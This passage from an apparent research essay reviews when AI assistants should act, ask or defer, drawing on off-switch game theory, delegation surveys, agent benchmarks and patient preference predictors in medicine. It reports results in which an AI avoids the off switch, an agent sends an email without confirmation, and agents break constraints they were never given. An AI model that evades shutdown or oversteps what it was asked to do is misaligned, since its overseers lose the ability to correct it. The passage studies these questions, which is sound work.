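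That result is uncomfortable because an overconfident assistant most needs a veto but, by its own calculations, has the least reason to offer one. Making the assistant less confident also has a drawback. *The Off-Switch Game* and *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) both describe a balance, since a robot that is too unsure of what people want keeps checking with them and is of little use.

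A person can also make the mistake of approving everything. Asking her then leads to the same action the AI would have taken without asking, and it interrupts her.

Even a person who reasons perfectly may know less than the assistant. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) lets each side in the original game have private information, and shows that the best joint strategy then sometimes has the AI avoid the off switch. For instance, if the assistant has read the shelter's accounts but can send only a one-line message, the woman might veto a donation she would have approved had she read the accounts herself. More communication never lowers the expected payoff in this game, but a limited amount of it can make the AI defer less. These results concern the strategy with the best average outcome, and a woman who wants the final say might reject that strategy and accept slightly worse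 donations.

### Which tasks people would hand over

Better outcomes are the only reason for asking considered so far, but people may also value a say in the decision for its own sake. Or they may dislike interruptions so much that they would put up with some mistakes to avoid them. In the experiment by Park and colleagues, refusals rose from 12% to 38% when the AI would act instead of advise, but that comparison covered only six situations.

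In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026) surveyed 289 adults in the United States, all of whom had used AI before, about 45 tasks in nine areas of life. Each participant saw one randomly chosen task from each area and rated how much of it they would want an AI to do, if the AI could do all of it, from 0 ("none") to 4 ("the entire amount").

| Area | Average | "None" | "The entire amount" |
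|---|---|---|---|
| Travel | 2.40 | 10.4% | 21.1% |
| Personal finance | 2.07 | 18.7% | 17.0% |
| Mental health and emotional support | 1.51 | 31.8% | 10.0% |
| All nine areas | 2.06 | 16.0% | 15.0% |

Communication averaged 2.37, close to travel, and had the largest share of people who would hand over everything (25.3%). Work, physical health and creative tasks averaged just under 2. People were more divided on money, with both extremes more common than in the survey as a whole, so any single default for handling people's money would suit many of them badly.

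Trust in the agent was the strongest predictor of how much automation people wanted. With other factors held constant, each extra point of trust on a five-point scale was associated with wanting 0.47 points more automation. People also wanted more automation if they liked the idea of the AI taking the lead, had already used AI for the task, or expected to save money. They wanted less if they worried that automation would make their lives less fulfilling. Privacy concerns made no measurable difference after the same adjustments. These results don't establish causation, since people who enjoy handing over a task may come to trust the agent that does it.

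Wheeler and colleagues conclude that people often prefer "bounded autonomy", in which the AI does much of the work while the person stays involved or keeps the final say. One participant wanted an AI to find appointment times but "ask for my approval before confirming any appointment". Their count of such answers only weakly supports this conclusion. Participants gave 2,156 usable descriptions of how the AI should do a task. They asked it to carry out the task itself in 48% of these and explicitly kept a right to review, approve or override in only 8.8%. The question did not mention approval, so other participants may have assumed they had that right or not thought about it. Participants who wanted no AI involvement in a task did not see the question.

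The tasks were hypothetical, and 88% of participants considered themselves at least moderately knowledgeable about AI. The survey also measured how much work people would hand over, not what the AI should do in situations their instructions don't cover. Someone can want an AI to book a whole trip and still expect a message if the airline cancels the flight.

### An email sent without a last look

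In *Assistant or Actor?* (Pochampally, An and Chen, 2026), twenty computer science undergraduates at Virginia Tech worked through five tasks with OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on the user's own computer. The agent looked up a tuition deadline, wrote and sent an email to a professor, compared internship offers, planned a schedule, and checked which file was the final version of an assignment. The documents were invented, and the agent used a test email account.

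After each task, the students rated from 1 to 5 the agent's work and how much they wanted it to ask before acting. For the email, the first rating averaged 3.70 and the second 4.65. On the other four tasks, the second rating never averaged above 2.85. All 20 students objected that the agent had sent the email without asking them to confirm, and 18 said they had wanted a preview. Pochampally and colleagues call this reaction "delegation regret", meaning that the user accepts that the agent did the job competently but regrets that it acted without explicit permission.

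The task was to draft and send an email. One student acknowledged having told the agent to send it but still wanted a check, because "I could have wanted it to include or exclude some particular context". A finished draft gives people a chance to notice what they left out of their instructions or had not yet realized they wanted. Similarly, the woman may discover what she thinks about the food bank only when the assistant proposes it.

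Twenty students from one university are too few to show how common this reaction is, and they all did the tasks in the same order. The email was also the lowest rated of the five tasks (the others all scored 4.30 or above), so some students may have been unhappy with the writing. The researchers also encouraged complaints by asking for the most confusing or risky part of each task, and a student could call the missing confirmation the biggest risk without regretting the email. The ratings on asking first are harder to dismiss, because the students answered the same question after every task and only the email scored high.

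Pochampally and colleagues suspect that the email stood out because nobody could take it back and someone else would see it. They doubt that high stakes were the reason, since checking the assignment mattered more yet produced little demand for approval. But in that task the agent only identified a file, and the student still decided whether to submit it. The comparison is better evidence that people distinguish advice from action than that they don't care about stakes. The woman's donation resembles the email because she may not get the money back and someone else receives it.

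The complaint about the scheduling task was milder. Eight students were surprised to find that the agent had saved a file to their folder without telling them. Not being told seems to have bothered them more than the file itself, and a short report afterwards would have solved that without interrupting anyone.

### What people do as they gain experience

People who use an agent every day seem to want fewer questions than these students did. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) draws on records from Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Claude Code asks for permission before each action by default, but users can turn on automatic approval for everything. People with fewer than 50 sessions did so in about 20% of sessions, and people with 750 sessions did so in over 40%.

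More experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, on about 9% of turns compared with 5% for users with around 10 sessions. A turn is a stretch of work between Claude starting and stopping.

Anthropic interprets the two trends as a change in how people supervise. New users check each action in advance, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. If this interpretation is right, people come to trust the agent with individual steps but still want control over the result.

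Fatigue could also explain the rise in automatic approval. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93% of permission prompts and, over time, stop paying close attention to what they approve. Someone who has stopped reading the prompts has already given up the veto, so turning the prompts off only saves clicks. But a high acceptance rate doesn't prove that the prompts are useless. If the other 7% were bad actions, and the values were +10 and −20 as before, a careful user would gain 1.4 per prompt on average, while a user who approved everything would gain nothing.

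The rise in interruptions suggests that experienced users haven't simply stopped watching, but this evidence is weaker than it first appears. Once users turn off the prompts, interrupting is the main way left to object to an action. Experienced users may also take on harder tasks that need more correction, as Anthropic acknowledges. Some users may have wanted automatic approval from the first day but taken a while to change the default. Those who reach 750 sessions are heavy users, who may always have been more willing than others to let the agent run.

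The figures therefore can't separate preference, trust and fatigue, but they show that many people stop approving every step when they can check the work afterwards. Programmers can test code and usually undo a change. Anthropic expects the shift may be slower in fields where checking the work takes as much expertise as doing it. In a sample of nearly a million actions by agents across its wider customer base, only 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. A programmer could let an agent edit files freely and still want to see an email before it goes out, without being inconsistent.

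The records also show that an agent can usefully ask about more than permission. When Claude Code stopped on its own, it was most often to offer a choice between approaches (35%), and less often to get approval (11%). Users most commonly interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), which suggests that they often had information the agent had not asked for. These percentages are approximate because Claude itself sorted the reasons into categories.

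### Whether models ask at the right moments

An assistant willing to ask must still recognize when it should. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) tested ten models on 156 short scenarios. In each, the model reads an instruction, some context and a proposed action, then chooses to act, ask for permission, request a missing fact, or refuse. The benchmark includes 48 pairs of scenarios designed to differ in a single feature. In one pair, a user wants an agent to clean up generated files, and the agent proposes either to move a thumbnail to the trash, where the user can recover it for 30 days, or to delete it permanently.

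The models, which included GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.6 Flash, responded to some features much more than others:

| Change to the scenario | Change in how often models acted without asking (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| The user had not requested the action | −78 to −100 |
| The action was irreversible | −17 to −63 |
| A mistake would cost more | 0 to −65 |
| Other people would see the result | +2 to −17 |

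An audience had only a small effect, even though it may have been part of what troubled the students about the email. By contrast, the models were very reluctant to do something the user had not requested. Three computer science students who labelled the scenarios were less reluctant, and their votes for acting fell only from 81% to 53%. The effects may be specific to these scenarios, because each feature was tested on three families of situations, and 13 of the 24 pairs on stakes and reversibility also changed something else.

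The models chose the same response as the majority of the annotators 51–73% of the time. A high score doesn't guarantee good judgment. Pochampally wrote a crude keyword rule after seeing the scenarios, and it agreed with the annotators 69% of the time, more often than eight of the ten models. Yet the rule's decision changed in only 9 of the 48 pairs. The annotators were unanimous on just 79 scenarios. If people differ this much about when an agent should check with them, no model can ask at the right moment for everyone without learning about each user.

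The models also asked much less when they had to do the work. Pochampally turned 48 of the scenarios into tasks with simulated tools and gave the models a way to question the user. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite had chosen to ask for permission in 47.5% of its judgments about these scenarios, but it ended only 4.2% of the tasks with a question. All ten models asked less often in the tasks. Unlike the judgments, the tasks didn't include a proposed action or mention permission, so the model had to come up with both. Pochampally can't tell which difference caused the drop, but a personal assistant doing real tasks works under much the same conditions.

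Written rules may help a great deal. When three of the models received an explicit policy on when to act and when to ask, they were 97–100% accurate. The woman could not have been expected to foresee the shelter's closure, but the rule "ask me before you send money to anyone new" would have covered it. Keeping the assistant's question simple would also help. After a plain request for permission, models acted on the reply "Yes, go ahead with that action" 97.5% of the time, compared with 65% when the question had also offered an alternative.

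Sometimes an agent doesn't ask because it has no sign that anything is missing. In *AM-BENCH*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) took 48 computer tasks with complete instructions and made each less clear in six ways, by blurring or removing the goal, the context, or the constraints on what the agent was allowed to do. They ran five models in four harnesses (the software that manages a model's context and tools), for 20,160 runs in total.

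| Instructions | Finished the task | Kept to the constraints | Did both | Did both, if users had answered the agents' questions (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% | n/a |
| Goal missing | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% | 36.6% |
| Context missing | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% | 29.1% |
| Constraints missing | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% | 3.2% |

Nobody answered the agents' questions in the experiment, so the last column estimates what answers would have done. Huang and colleagues replaced the result of each run in which an agent asked a question with the average result for the same task with complete instructions. Answers would have nearly tripled the success rate when the goal was missing, but they would have made little difference when constraints were missing, because the agents rarely asked.

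How often agents asked depended more on the harness than on the model. In one harness, NullClaw, they asked in 26.6% of runs with unclear or incomplete instructions, compared with 8.5–10.7% in the other three. Someone who switches apps may therefore be asked more or less often, even if the model is the same.

Missing constraints are especially hard for an agent to catch, and it is a little unfair to blame it for breaking a rule that nobody gave it, as a new employee might. An agent without a goal can't proceed, so it has a reason to stop, but an agent that is only missing a constraint can finish the task and report success. Calculating the value of a question doesn't solve this, because the agent has to use its own probabilities. If it sees no chance that the person would object, it will calculate that asking gains nothing. Suppose the woman refuses to support shelters that put down healthy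 animals but has never mentioned it. Her assistant could send $200 to such a shelter without suspecting that there was anything to ask.

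## Deciding for a person who cannot be asked

An AI assistant can usually ask a question and wait for a reply, but doctors often can't. Funer and Hempeler report in *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* (2026) that about a quarter to a third of adults in hospital lack the capacity to decide for themselves when a key decision is due. Somebody else then has to work out what the patient's values imply for a case the patient may never have considered. Medicine has the longest history of research on how people want others to do this.

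*A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of S, a married woman of 26 whose heart stops. She survives, but lack of oxygen severely damages her brain. Six months later she is in a persistent vegetative state and depends on tube feeding. Her doctors discuss with her family whether to continue the feeding or let her die. S left no instructions, and her husband and parents strongly disagree about what she would have wanted.

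### Three grounds for a decision

Ethicists call the person who decides for a patient, usually a close relative, a surrogate. Surrogates have three possible grounds for a decision, in order of priority:

1. The patient's own instructions. These may be in an advance directive, a document in which people state, while they still have capacity, which treatments they would want or who should decide for them. What the patient told a doctor or relative also counts.
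2. Substituted judgment, which means deciding as the patient would have decided if able to. The surrogate works from the patient's values, past choices and remarks on related subjects. A classic text tells surrogates to imagine that the patient "miraculously were to awaken for a few moments" and made the decision.
3. The best-interest standard, or what is good for the patient. In practice surrogates ask what a reasonable person would prefer in the circumstances. This standard is for patients who never had capacity, or whose values nobody knows.

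S left no instructions, and her family can't agree on what she would have decided. Her best interests are also unclear, because reasonable people disagree about whether life in her condition is better than death.

Substituted judgment and best interest can conflict. Some Jehovah's Witnesses refuse blood transfusions in all circumstances. A surrogate using substituted judgment would refuse on such a patient's behalf, while one who judged best interest by most reasonable people's wishes would probably agree to the transfusion.

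Funer and Hempeler give two reasons why a directive outranks any reconstruction of the patient's wishes. First, it is better evidence, because the patient actually formed and expressed the preference. Second, they follow the philosophers Buchanan and Brock in calling directives "performative", meaning that a patient who writes one is making a choice as well as giving evidence of their wishes. On this view, the directive would still stand even if a computer model gave an 80% chance that the patient would have chosen differently.

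### Why directives miss most cases

Most people never write an advance directive, and many who write one only name a relative to decide for them. Other directives are too vague to apply, or cover the wrong situation. *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* (Sim, Quek and colleagues, 2025) reports that clinicians often can't open forms a patient completed elsewhere, and that many people don't know they can update theirs.

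Even a careful directive covers only the situations its author thought of, as in the case of the closed animal shelter. It may also express a choice that its author would no longer make. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites a review which found that most people's wishes about end-of-life care are stable, but that about 30% of patients change theirs unpredictably.

Some patients want others to be able to depart from their instructions when that would be better for them. *How strictly do dialysis patients want their advance directives followed?* (Sehgal, Galbraith and colleagues, 1992) asked 150 patients whether they would want to stay on dialysis if they developed advanced Alzheimer's disease. It then asked how much leeway a doctor and surrogate should have to override that answer if doing so was in the patient's best interests.

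| Leeway to override the directive | Share of patients |
|---|---|
| None | 39% |
| A little | 19% |
| A lot | 11% |
| Complete | 31% |

The two extremes account for 70% of the answers, so no single rule would suit most of these patients. A doctor who always followed the directive to the letter would go against the wishes of the 61% who wanted at least some leeway, and one who felt free to set it aside would go against the 39% who wanted none. A doctor can't tell from the directive which kind of patient wrote it, unless someone asked the patient how much leeway to allow.

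Dialysis patients know more than most people about living with a burdensome treatment, but they still had to imagine having dementia. They were also asked to assume that overriding would be in their best interests. In a hospital, that is often disputed, and people might give less leeway to a relative who could be wrong about it.

### How well surrogates do, and what a predictor would add

When there is no usable directive, the decision depends on how well the surrogate knows what the patient would want. *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* (Howard, Rivlin and colleagues, 2022) reports that in studies that gave patients and surrogates the same hypothetical scenarios, surrogates correctly predicted whether the patient would accept a treatment 54–68% of the time. Random guessing would have been right half the time. Doctors did worse than relatives. Studies have also found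 that surrogates were no more accurate if they had talked with the patient beforehand, which is the standard advice.

The task also does lasting harm to many surrogates. In one study that Howard and colleagues cite, a third of those who decided for relatives in intensive care developed symptoms associated with post-traumatic stress disorder. Among those who made end-of-life decisions, nearly 82% did.

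The bioethicists Annette Rid and David Wendler formally proposed a statistical aid, the patient preference predictor, in 2014. It would work as follows:

1. Researchers ask a large, representative sample of the public which treatments they would want in various medical situations. They also record each person's age, gender, insurance status and similar facts.
2. They fit a model that relates these facts to the answers.
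3. When a patient such as S loses capacity, clinicians enter her details and her medical situation.
4. The model estimates how likely someone like her is to want the treatment. It might find, for instance, that most young women of her background would not want tube feeding to continue.

Funer and Hempeler describe three roles that Rid and Wendler envisaged for the prediction. It could only inform the discussion between the surrogate and the doctors. It could be a "weak default", which they follow unless the surrogate objects. Or it could be a "strong default", which they follow unless there is a compelling reason to think it contradicts the patient's values, so a surrogate who disagrees would have to argue against a numerical prediction.

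### What patients and surrogates think of it

Substituted judgment assumes that patients care most about getting the treatment they would have chosen. *Patients' priorities for treatment decision making during periods of incapacity* (Rid, Wesley and colleagues, 2014) tested this assumption with a survey completed by 1,169 patients at a specialist hospital. The patients picked the most important of eight goals for decisions made if they lost capacity.

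| Most important goal | Share of patients |
|---|---|
| Getting treatments they want or avoiding ones they don't | 38.8% |
| Sparing their family stress or expense | 20.0% |
| Having their family help to decide | 14.6% |
| No single goal | 25.0% |

The assumption holds for more patients than any alternative, but not for a majority. A patient who worries most about her family's distress might prefer a decision they can accept to the one she would have made herself. However, at least 80% of the patients rated six of the eight goals as important, so few can have been indifferent to their treatment.

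In the same survey, 78.9% of patients said they would want doctors and family to use the predictor if a car accident left them unable to decide, and 15.2% said they would not (Refolo, Sacchini and colleagues, *Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?*, 2025). The figures on priorities and on the predictor were published in separate papers but come from the same sample, so they don't confirm each other. About 40% of the patients approached did not respond.

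The 78.9% supported a tool that would help a family and its doctors, provided it made surrogates more accurate, so the figure doesn't show support for letting a computer decide. The patients answered before language models like today's existed. Supporters mentioned relief for their relatives as well as a better chance of the right treatment, which fits the priorities in the table.

Howard and colleagues interviewed 26 people who had made at least one medical decision for an incapacitated adult in the previous three years. Twenty-one would support using the predictor if it improved accuracy. "Two heads are better than one," said one. Another valued it as a starting point because "it's not saying it's going to make a decision for you". The other five would not use it because they had based their decisions on the patient's best interests and so did not need a prediction.

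The surrogates were less willing to give up control. A major theme of the interviews was that surrogates, not the patient's preferences, should determine how decisions are made, including whether to use a predictor. Howard and colleagues consider this a fundamental disagreement between surrogates and patients. If S had wanted her family to use a predictor and her husband refused, most ethicists who accept substituted judgment would have to side with S, because her wishes about how to decide count too. Her husband might disagree, since he would have to live with the decision.

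Some surrogates also feared that hospitals would use predictions to deny expensive care, or that the predictions would be biased against minorities. The fear about money is understandable, because Refolo and colleagues found lower healthcare costs among the advantages claimed in published arguments for AI predictors. The study of surrogates had 26 volunteers, whom clinicians had put forward, so it can show what worries surrogates have but not how common they are.

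### From people like her to her own words

A population-based predictor would give the same answer for S as for any other patient with the same details. Earp and colleagues therefore propose a personalized one, which they call the P4. It would start with a language model and give it further training, known as fine-tuning, on text by or about the patient:

1. With S's earlier permission, or failing that her surrogate's, developers collect her emails, posts, medical records and any answers she gave to questions about treatment.
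2. They fine-tune the model on this material. They can give medical records more weight than, say, her shopping history by running the model through them more times.
3. Her family and doctors describe her situation to the model and ask what she would want.
4. The model predicts which treatment she would choose, how she would want others to make the decision, and how certain and how strong these preferences are.

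The third and fourth steps resemble those of the older predictor, but they use different evidence. Most women of S's age and background might refuse tube feeding, while her own writing suggests she would want it. The two methods can be combined by training a model on population surveys and then fine-tuning it on S's words. In the Bayesian terms used earlier, the population supplies the prior and S's record updates it.

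No one had tested a complete P4 when Earp and colleagues wrote their paper. The closest examples were models fine-tuned on academics' published work, including one that answered new questions much as the philosopher Daniel Dennett did. Those models imitated how people write and argue, which is different from predicting what treatment a person would choose.

### Accuracy so far

Researchers have since built a simpler predictor. *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025) used data on 1,811 people in Switzerland to predict whether each would want cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR) if their heart and breathing stopped. One model used demographic facts, another used the kind of information found in medical records, and a third used richer information about the person's preferences. The best accuracy was 70.6%, slightly above the usual range for human surrogates, which tops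 out at about 68%. All three models also did better than the participants' own partners, a fairer comparison because it involves the same people and the same question.

A general-purpose language model has done about as well on hypothetical treatment choices. In *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, Cheng gave GPT-4 a person's answers to sample questions and asked it to predict their other answers. It was right about 70% of the time in two experiments. In another, accuracy rose from 53% with five sample answers to 64% with ten, then levelled off.

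As in the lottery experiment, these percentages should be compared with a baseline. If 60% of people want CPR, a rule that always answers "yes" is right 60% of the time. A predictor with 70% accuracy is only ten percentage points better, and it is still wrong about three patients in ten.

A predictor that matches surrogates could still help them. Suppose it is right 70% of the time, the surrogate is right 68% of the time, and their errors are independent. Both are right in 0.70 × 0.68 = 47.6% of cases and both are wrong in 0.30 × 0.32 = 9.6%, so when they agree:

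P(right | they agree) = 0.476 / (0.476 + 0.096) ≈ 0.83

A surrogate whose view matched the prediction could reasonably feel more confident. When the two disagree, however, the predictor is right only 52% of the time. A surrogate who overrode every prediction they disagreed with would be right 68% of the time, as before. Under a weak default, decisions therefore improve only if surrogates give way when they are unsure and hold firm when they know. But the surrogate's and predictor's errors probably aren't independent, because an unusual patient is hard for everyone to predict, so when the two agree they are right somewhat less than 83% of the time.

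Nobody can check such predictions on the patients who need them. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026), in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, accept that a patient may leave no record of the relevant preference, die without regaining capacity, or recover with different views. They propose testing predictors on people who still have capacity, as the Swiss researchers did, and comparing the predictors with surrogates on the same cases. That seems the best test available, although it measures how well a predictor matches questionnaire answers, which healthy people may give casually.

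### Training an agent to speak for you

Sim and colleagues let people try something closer to a personal AI proxy. Fifteen people in Singapore, aged 40 or over, told an agent built on GPT-4o which daily activities and goals of care mattered to them, and how much pain and expense they would accept for a longer life. They then considered five scenarios, from a treatable infection to the last weeks of life with relatives disagreeing. In each, they decided whether they would want CPR, read the agent's recommendation and reasoning, and gave feedback that shaped its next recommendation.

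Participants agreed with the agent in 65 of 75 cases, or 86.7%. In nine of those cases, the participant had first chosen the opposite answer, then switched to the agent's. The agent therefore matched people's own first choices in only 56 cases, or 75%. Giving everyone the more popular answer to each scenario would have matched 53. That method requires knowing the popular answers in advance, which the agent did not, but the small difference is still weak evidence that the agent had learned much about individuals.

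Kenny Choo, one of the researchers, told Asia Research News (*Speaking for patients who cannot speak for themselves*) that he would "caution against reading 86.7 percent as a success metric". Agreement could also be high because people defer to a machine or because the model is agreeable. One participant complained that the agent "never said no". Another was pleased that it gave her "words to describe what I'm feeling", but Choo sees a risk there too, because someone who adopts the agent's phrasing may also adopt its position.

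In nine of the 19 cases where the agent disagreed with a participant, the participant switched to the agent's answer. The agent may have reminded these people of something they cared about and had overlooked, in which case their second answer is the better guide to their values. Or it may have talked them into its own answer. Changing nearly half of the contested answers is a lot of influence for a system meant to learn what the person wants.

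Participants imagined that such an agent could help them clarify their values, let them rehearse hard decisions, defend their wishes in a family dispute, or act as a proxy whose decisions a human must approve. Individuals often moved between these ideas during the discussion, so the study doesn't show which one people would choose.

### A right prediction for the wrong reasons

Some philosophers would object to relying on a population-based predictor even if it correctly concluded that S would refuse tube feeding. Her reasons might have concerned her faith or her grandmother's long illness, but the predictor used her age and gender. On the strictest version of the objection, a decision on her behalf should draw only on reasons, values and evidence she would have considered herself.

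Earp and colleagues designed the personalized predictor largely to meet this objection, since it would learn from S's own words. It only partly succeeds. A model trained on her emails might give the right answer because she shares a turn of phrase with people who refuse treatment, and nobody could easily tell. A surrogate can at least explain a decision in terms S would recognize.

The objection may also set a stricter standard than most patients would. Nearly four in five of the patients surveyed would accept a predictor that had no information about their reasons if it made their relatives' predictions more accurate. In the experiment with AI advisors described earlier, people showed no clear preference for an advisor that shared their reasons over one that only reached the same verdict. Neither result refutes the philosophers' claim about what respect for a patient requires. But a patient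 who has agreed to the use of statistics has given a reason of her own for using them.

Funer and Hempeler argue that even an accurate prediction is still an inference about S, whereas a directive is something she did. They would rather see developers use AI to help people write directives than to replace the missing ones. In their 2026 reply, Earp and colleagues welcome a suggestion that combines the two, in which a predictor fills in a draft directive and the person corrects and approves it while still able to. The directive would then be the person's own choice, provided the approval was real. The reversals in Singapore suggest, however, that many people would accept a plausible draft that they would not have written.

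*P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* (2026) argues against the personalized predictor. If S once emailed a friend about what she would want in a coma, her family should read that email in its full context and doesn't need a model to imitate her. If she never wrote anything relevant, a model that can write in her style has no obvious way to predict what treatment she would choose. Finding one email among fifty thousand would help the family, but a search tool could do that and show them the original. The case for the predictor is strongest when S left many small clues that each reveal little. Experiments could settle whether a model can combine such clues into a sound prediction about treatment.

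A predictor can also be accurate on average but much less accurate for some groups. In a hypothetical example, a model is right for 73% of patients in a majority group and 43% of patients in a minority group that makes up a tenth of the total. Its overall accuracy is 70%, but it is less accurate than a coin flip for the minority group. *Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making* (2025) warns that medical records often leave out the preferences of marginalized patients and that models trained on whole populations may underrepresent minority values. In the United States, Black and Hispanic patients are less likely than white patients to have orders against resuscitation, partly because of historical mistrust and partly because of cultural differences.

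Models trained on one person's data should do better here, as the same paper acknowledges. But where that person's record is thin, a language model must rely on its general assumptions. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) found that language models' choices between patients mostly followed the majority view among humans, particularly in favouring the young. The majority view may be a harmless starting point, provided the patient's own words can change the model's answer.

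### Patients with no preference to predict

The predictors all assume that S had a preference, or would have formed a definite one. She may never have thought about vegetative states, and if she had woken for a few moments she might have said that she didn't know. Participants in Singapore attributed 76% of their decisions to details of the scenario, and one said that "minute nuances" changed her choice. The question itself may create the preference that a predictor reports, as with the woman's reply about the closed shelter.

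As a partial answer, Earp and colleagues propose that the model also estimate how certain the patient would be. If it predicted that S would refuse tube feeding but had no firm view, her family would know they were free to consider other things, such as her comfort or their own ability to cope. The danger is a model that can't detect when a patient has no preference. A figure of 55% might mean that S would be torn, or that she had a firm view the model couldn't detect. Her family should respond very differently in the two cases, but they couldn't tell them apart from the number alone.

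Surrogates face this difficulty too, and may be less aware of it, so giving up on prediction wouldn't remove it. A husband asked what his wife would want will usually give an answer, even if he is guessing. Wrong guesses are also worse for some patients than for others, but average accuracy counts them all equally. Someone with no settled view may be content with either decision, while the Jehovah's Witness would regard a mistaken transfusion as a grave wrong.

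### Patients who would rather trust a relative

Some people would rather have their daughter decide for them and make an honest mistake than have a computer predict their choice correctly. They may think the decision belongs to someone who loves them, or want their daughter to have the authority for her own sake. Howard and colleagues cite several studies in which most patients wanted loved ones to decide for them. The preference was especially strong among African American patients, who more often suspected that the health system would limit their treatment. If a patient wants their daughter to decide, a predictor that overruled her would violate that wish even if it predicted the right treatment.

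Most supporters of a predictor would use it only to inform the discussion, leaving the decision to the daughter. Even then, she may find it hard to disagree with a figure of 85%, or feel guiltier if she does. A predictor meant to relieve surrogates could therefore add to their burden, though no one has yet measured this effect in a hospital.

Earp and colleagues would also have the model predict whether the patient wanted relatives involved. This is somewhat circular, because a predictor would be used to find out whether the patient would have objected to predictors. Roughly one patient in seven would not want one, and it would already have been used on them by the time it predicted their objection. Asking for permission in advance avoids this problem, but most people never write an advance directive and probably wouldn't fill in a permission form either. Rid and colleagues recommend that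 doctors ask patients how they want decisions made, as well as which treatments they want. Asking how they want decisions made takes less time than writing a directive, and the answer applies to situations that nobody foresaw.

The argument from trust also assumes that the patient has someone to trust. Six of the 15 participants in Singapore could not name such a person. Patients without close family may get a public guardian who has never met them, and a prediction based on their own words could then be the only part of the decision that draws on any knowledge of them.

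### From the hospital to the everyday assistant

The woman with the $200 donation can still answer a message. Substituted judgment is justified in medicine because the patient can't answer, so it doesn't generally justify an assistant guessing when it could ask. The best-interest standard suits assistants even less. A surrogate may have to use it when nothing is known about a patient's values, but an assistant that moved the woman's money into her pension for her own good would be overriding a competent adult.

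The support for predictors doesn't carry over directly either, because patients approved of a tool that would advise their family and doctors. When an assistant sends money by itself, no relative reviews the prediction first. The closest equivalent of the weak default is an assistant that announces what it expects her to want and goes ahead unless she objects. But she can object only if she sees the message, whereas a surrogate is already present.

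The question that Sehgal and colleagues asked dialysis patients does carry over to AI assistants. The patients disagreed sharply about how strictly their instructions should be followed, and people may well disagree about instructions on shopping and charity too. An assistant could therefore ask, when it takes an instruction, "If something changes that you haven't mentioned, should I stick to this or use my judgment?" Unlike an incapacitated patient, the woman could revise her answer after the first unexpected change.

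It also matters that an instruction is a choice, not just another clue to weigh against past behaviour. Suppose the woman had written "if the shelter closes, keep the money", and an assistant inferred from her browsing that she now preferred the food bank. The assistant would have a reason to raise the matter with her, but not to send the food bank the money.

An everyday assistant has one large advantage over a hospital's predictor because the person comes back. She can say whether the next town's shelter was what she wanted, and over many small decisions the assistant can learn how good its guesses are. But if it first tells her what it did and why, she may change her mind and agree with its choice, as the participants in Singapore did in nine of 19 cases. Sim and colleagues could count those cases only because they had recorded each person's choice before revealing the agent's. To measure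 its accuracy reliably, an assistant would likewise have to sometimes ask the woman where she would have sent the money before telling her where it went.

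## Holding back when a person's values are unclear

Suppose the payment is due while the woman is trekking without a signal. Her assistant can't ask her, and its predictions about her aren't very reliable. A conservative assistant picks an option that she would find tolerable whatever her values are. Here that seems to mean leaving the $200 in her account.

### The average and the worst case

Say the assistant has narrowed her values to three hypotheses. She may want to help animals near her home, or she may want to help as many animals as possible. Or she may want to help animals but refuse to support any shelter that puts down healthy ones, as the shelter in the next town does. The invented scores below show how good each option would be for her under each hypothesis.

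| Option | Animals near home (0.6) | As many as possible (0.3) | No shelter that kills healthy animals (0.1) | Average | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another shelter | 100 | 20 | −50 | 61 | −50 |
| A national charity | 0 | 100 | 80 | 38 | 0 |
| Keeping the money | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 |

An assistant that maximizes expected value compares the probability-weighted averages and sends the money to the other shelter, while one that follows the worst-case rule compares the lowest scores and keeps the money.

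Both rules have a weakness. Under the first, the assistant accepts a one in ten chance of funding something she abhors. The second leaves out the probabilities, so the assistant would keep the money even if the third hypothesis had one chance in ten thousand. A compromise is to score each option by a mixture of its average and its worst case. Here, the assistant keeps the money once the worst case counts for more than about 28% of the mixture. But somebody has to choose that percentage, and the woman has probably never thought about it.

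The worst-case rule also depends on which options the assistant considers. Suppose it could split the gift, with $70 for the other shelter and $130 for the national charity. If the scores scale with the amounts, the split scores 35, 72 and 34.5, which is better than keeping the money under all three hypotheses. Even a very cautious assistant should then give the money away. But if giving $70 to a shelter she abhors would upset her as much as giving $200, the split scores only 2 under the third hypothesis, and keeping the money is again the safest choice.

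### What an instruction is evidence about

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) develops a version of this caution for robots. In its example, an engineer named Alice wants a robot to reach a target quickly. She expects it to meet grass and dirt, so she writes a reward function (a formula that scores the robot's behaviour) that favours short routes and penalizes grass. The robot then comes to lava, which Alice never considered. Her formula has no penalty for lava, so a robot that takes it literally may drive straight in.

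Hadfield-Menell and colleagues treat the formula as evidence of what Alice wants, and only for the terrain she had in mind when she wrote it. The method has four steps:

1. The robot starts with many candidates for Alice's true reward. Some penalize lava heavily, some ignore it, and some even favour it.
2. For each candidate, it calculates how well Alice's formula would have served her on the terrain she expected. The better the result, the likelier she was to write that formula:

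   P(formula | true reward) ∝ e^(β × true value of the resulting behaviour on the expected terrain)

Here β measures how good Alice is at writing reward functions. The robot then applies Bayes' rule. The expected terrain had no lava, so candidates that differ only about lava explain Alice's reward function equally well, and the robot remains as unsure about lava as it was at the start. Finally, it samples the remaining candidates and plans the route with the best worst case, which goes around the lava.

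The fourth step is essential because a robot that maximized the average of the candidate reward functions would act as if their mean were its only reward function. Its uncertainty would not affect what it did.

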